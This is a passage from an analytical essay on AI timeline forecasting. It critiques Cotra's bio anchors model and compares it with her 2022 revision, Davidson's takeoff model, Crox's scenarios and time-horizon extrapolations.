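If one input caused most of the error, a better forecaster might have allowed for it. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued in 2022 that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used a probability distribution for the compute requirement but single values for the price of compute and the pace of algorithmic progress. He also thought algorithms were improving faster than she had assumed. Astral Codex Ten adds that if these inputs had been distributions, a formal sensitivity analysis could have shown how much the forecast depended on them.

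Suppose a forecaster in 2020, unsure which halving time was right, had given equal weight to three years, 16 months and eight months. If the price and spending assumptions are again unchanged and the ceilings are ignored, these give an F for 2036 of about 18%, 28% and 53%. The average is 33%, nearly twice the figure from the three-year halving time alone.

Hobbhahn's version of the model had a median of 2036 for affordable compute. He used a halving time of 1.3 to 1.6 years, made the model smaller and changed the weights on the anchors. His only change that pushed the date later was to assume slower hardware progress, which he later decided was probably a mistake. By December 2023 he thought even his most aggressive forecast had been too cautious.

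*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* argues that better numbers would not have fixed the forecast. According to the essay, multiplying five guesses that are each off by a factor of two typically gives an answer off by less than a factor of five, because the errors partly cancel. But this fails if one guess has no connection to reality. The essay's own estimate of the number of car dealerships in the United States, made with this method, is off by a factor of ten, even though all the quantities are familiar.

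Errors in growth rates make this problem worse because they compound, so even a modest one can outweigh careful work on everything else. Cotra's error in algorithmic efficiency was a factor of about 77 after five years. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the error would reach a factor of a million by 2036.

The critique also objects to averaging the anchors. Nematode worms account for most of the computation in the evolution anchor, and the critique questions whether their nervous systems have any bearing on how much compute a transformative model needs. Astral Codex Ten defends the average by arguing that the highest and lowest anchors cancel, leaving a median close to the medium-horizon anchor. The reply is that cancelling two bad estimates doesn't make the result trustworthy, because whoever produced them probably produced the other estimates too.

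The cancellation is real for the median, but it doesn't help for 2036, because Cotra's original effective compute for that year is only slightly above the median of the short-horizon anchor. Her 18% therefore comes mostly from the lifetime and short-horizon anchors and depends heavily on the weights she gave them.

David Schneider-Joseph raised a different problem with the requirement, which Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* repeats. One of Cotra's comparisons used cases such as dialysis machines and kidneys, or solar panels and leaves, to suggest that an artificial system would be about 300 times less efficient than the brain. Most of these cases would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they can't show how good algorithms were in 2020. Yet the forecast uses the result as the requirement for 2020 algorithms and reduces it from that year on. If algorithms improve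 threefold a year, starting the reductions five years too early or too late changes the requirement by a factor of 240, and correcting the growth rate doesn't fix a wrong start date.

The two sides also disagree about whether AI has changed direction since 2020. The critique argues that letting models reason for longer is the kind of shift Yudkowsky expected. GPT-5 used only about 2.5 times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Astral Codex Ten accepts that the change was real but considers it too small to matter over a dozen orders of magnitude. A commenter on the critique estimated that it had brought about two years of progress nearly for free, and expected the benefit to run out because long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person.

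A forecaster can include this shift in effective compute by counting the gain from longer reasoning as algorithmic progress, but that is much easier to do afterwards. Nobody could have derived the gain from image-recognition data in 2020, so the critique has a good argument against precise dates. That doesn't show the whole method was useless, because physical compute grew roughly as Cotra expected and larger runs did produce better models.

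According to the critique, Yudkowsky was right and Cotra was wrong. But the evidence so far is mostly that other forecasters have moved towards earlier dates, which isn't enough to vindicate a method. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that in about 2000 Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted AGI in the late 2020s by comparing computers with the speed of the brain. Their date may turn out better than Cotra's even though they left out the cost of training. Hans Moravec used the same approach and in 1999 moved his date from 2010 to 2040.

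Cotra's model also did well against other formal models of the time. Epoch AI compared five models, and hers gave the highest probability of transformative AI by 2050, at 47%, while the others ranged from 8% to 25%. Someone who had used one of those instead would now have to make a larger correction to their forecast.

One commenter on the critique suggested not publishing a number. In 2015 the commenter had to estimate the 2025 market for carbon-fibre car parts, and found that reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed by a factor of more than 1,000. The final report explained this and offered a flowchart of possible developments instead of an estimate. That would have been a sensible choice for Cotra's median, but less useful for Open Philanthropy's question of whether TAI had at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, because none of the corrections above brings that probability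 below 10%.

### Cotra's revision in 2022

Cotra shortened her own forecast two years after the draft, well before most of this evidence existed.

| | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| TAI by 2030 | – | 15% |
| TAI by 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| Median | 2050 | 2040 |
| TAI by 2050 | 50% | 60% |

Her most important reason was that AI might only have to automate AI research, which lowered the compute requirement. She also gave more weight to the possibility that scaling a language model to about brain size would be enough, which implies an even shorter horizon than her short-horizon anchor. Her other reasons were cheaper hardware, the chance that success would attract more investment in research, and faster progress on some benchmarks than forecasters had predicted.

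Nearly all of these reasons change F or add automated research to the forecast. She didn't revise the conversion separately, and nothing on her list directly corrected the historical rate of algorithmic progress. Her new 35% for 2036 matches the result of correcting only that rate and keeping o at 3%, but the match is partly luck, since she reached her figure by lowering the requirement.

Cotra suspected she might still be revising her forecast too slowly, because a large change would make her earlier one look unreasonable. She also saw pressure toward shorter timelines, since most people around her expected TAI soon and had built careers on that expectation. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion with two other forecasters, her median for when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs was 13 years away, or about 2036. That milestone is narrower than tenfold growth, so the date isn't a straightforward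 revision of her 2040 estimate.

### Putting the bottlenecks inside the model

A modeller can let shortages and feedback affect the forecast as it runs, instead of forecasting compute and adjusting the answer afterwards. Tom Davidson did some of this in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. He asked how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to do all of them.

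The model uses Cotra's idea of a compute requirement and sets it at 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. In the model, AI can do some tasks with less. According to Crox, Davidson's central estimates are that AI needs 100 times more effective compute to go from doing 1% of tasks to 20%, and another 10,000 times more to reach 100%. As AI takes over research tasks, chips and algorithms improve faster, which increases effective compute and lets AI take over more tasks.

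Investment also grows as AI improves. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a "wakeup", when everyone sees that AI matters and much more money becomes available. Until then, only a few investors willing to take risks pay for large training runs. In the model, the wakeup happens when AI can do about 6% of all economic tasks or 20% of AI research tasks.

In the model, several inputs can run short. Training can use at most 10% of the world's AI chips, and with the original settings developers reach this limit in about 2029. After that, physical compute grows by only about 25% a year. New chip designs take a year to enter production. Research needs people and equipment as well as AI, so progress slows if the supply of people or equipment grows slowly.

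These additions replace part of the other-pathway probability. The model already includes automated research, and *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson's introduction to it, explains that his AGI could consist of many systems. A forecaster who uses the model's output as F shouldn't raise o again for either. The readiness adjustment is still necessary because the model has no delay for training and deploying new AI systems. It counts a task as automatable if firms could profitably adapt to using AI for it within a year, whether or not they do.

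Crox replaced this model's growth rates with Epoch AI's, which moved full economic automation from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also lowered the compute requirement, estimating that the best systems of late 2024 had used about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute and could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. If going from 1% to 100% of those tasks takes a millionfold increase in effective compute, full automation needs about 2 × 10³² FLOP instead of 10³⁶. The lower requirement alone moved the date from 2040 to 2032, and both changes together moved it to late 2028.

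Epoch AI's growth rates explain only about half of the model's shift to 2030, although Astral Codex Ten's review attributes the shift to Epoch AI's numbers. The rest depends on the 2.5% figure. Crox admits that this figure is hard to support with data and that a true value of 0.25% or 15% would substantially change the forecast. The figure rests partly on a METR test in which AI systems matched what human researchers achieved in about four hours, and well-defined test problems may be easier than ordinary research.

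Crox handled most other bottlenecks by judgement. Energy might block further growth at about 10²⁹ physical FLOP, chip production and data at about 10³⁰, and communication inside data centres at about 10³¹. The forecast allows for these limits by slowing compute growth from fourfold a year to 2.5-fold, without modelling each one. The data figure is generous, since Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to run out of public text at about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Crox left out political barriers but called them a major reason progress might be slower.

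Some of Crox's scenarios can now be checked. In the central one, AI can do at least 20% of AI research tasks by the end of 2026. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August is consistent with this, although leading work under supervision is not the same as automating tasks. In the aggressive scenario, AI can do every task by the end of 2026, which clearly will not happen. Crox also assumed that the leading models of 2027 would be trained in data centres costing about $10 billion, but later agreed with a reader that those data centres would very probably cost more.

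*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* points out that GATE, a model from Epoch AI, sets the compute needed for AGI in the same way as Cotra's anchors. An error in the anchors therefore affects GATE's dates too, however well GATE represents the economy. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario, kept the idea of effective compute but replaced the biological estimates of how much AGI would need with his own, so the most important number depends on one person's judgement.

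The AI Futures team also uses task length as a guide, and guesses that AI must handle tasks that take people a few weeks to a few months before it can seriously speed up its own development. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten put the time horizon of the best models at nearly one day. Getting from an eight-hour day to three working months, or about 500 hours, takes six doublings. At the recent pace of one doubling every 131 days, AI would reach that length around April 2028.

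This kind of extrapolation accounts for data, environments and engineering implicitly, because the past trend already reflects any shortages developers faced. It can't show the effect of a new shortage. A forecaster can model a new shortage by assuming that time horizons grow in step with effective compute. If growth in effective compute slowed from 10.7-fold to 5.6-fold a year, time horizons would double about every 180 days, and the forecast date would move to early 2029. If physical compute stopped growing and algorithms improved 2.25-fold a year, the date would move to 2032. This is a strong assumption, because reinforcement learning and longer reasoning have also lengthened time horizons.

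| Method | What can slow progress inside it | What is left to judgement | What it dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 model | Chip prices, spending, algorithms | Data, environments, engineering, other routes | Affordable compute |
| Davidson's 2023 model | Also investor interest, chip supply, research staff | Data, energy, politics, adoption | AI able to do 20% and 100% of tasks |
| Crox's scenarios | Slower growth in compute and algorithms, set by hand | Politics, adoption | Share of AI research tasks automated |
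| Time-horizon trend | Whatever slowed past progress | New shortages, reliability, how long a horizon is enough | Length of task completed half the time |

### Current forecasts and their milestones

Forecasts published since 2022 mostly give earlier dates than Cotra's original median, but few of them are about TAI as she defined it.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2022) | TAI | Median 2040 |
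| Cotra in *AI Timelines* (2023) | AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs | Median about 2036 |
| Crox (2025) | AI could do every economic task | Mean 2030, scenarios from 2026 to about 2035 |
| Redwood Research (2026) | AI research is fully automated | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 |
| Range of views in Astral Codex Ten (2026) | AGI | Late 2020s to 2040s |

Automating AI research could come several years before TAI. Even Crox's "full economic automation" means only that AI could do each task after firms spent up to a year adjusting. Building enough robots for physical work could take longer than that. Adding the three years suggested earlier for adoption would move Crox's date of 2030 to about 2033 for TAI, or slightly earlier if the year of adjustments overlaps with those three years.

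Better data on compute hasn't removed the disagreement, either. In *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo expected AI to be able to do nearly all remote jobs in four years, Cotra in 13 and Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, in 40. All three had spent hundreds of hours on the question.
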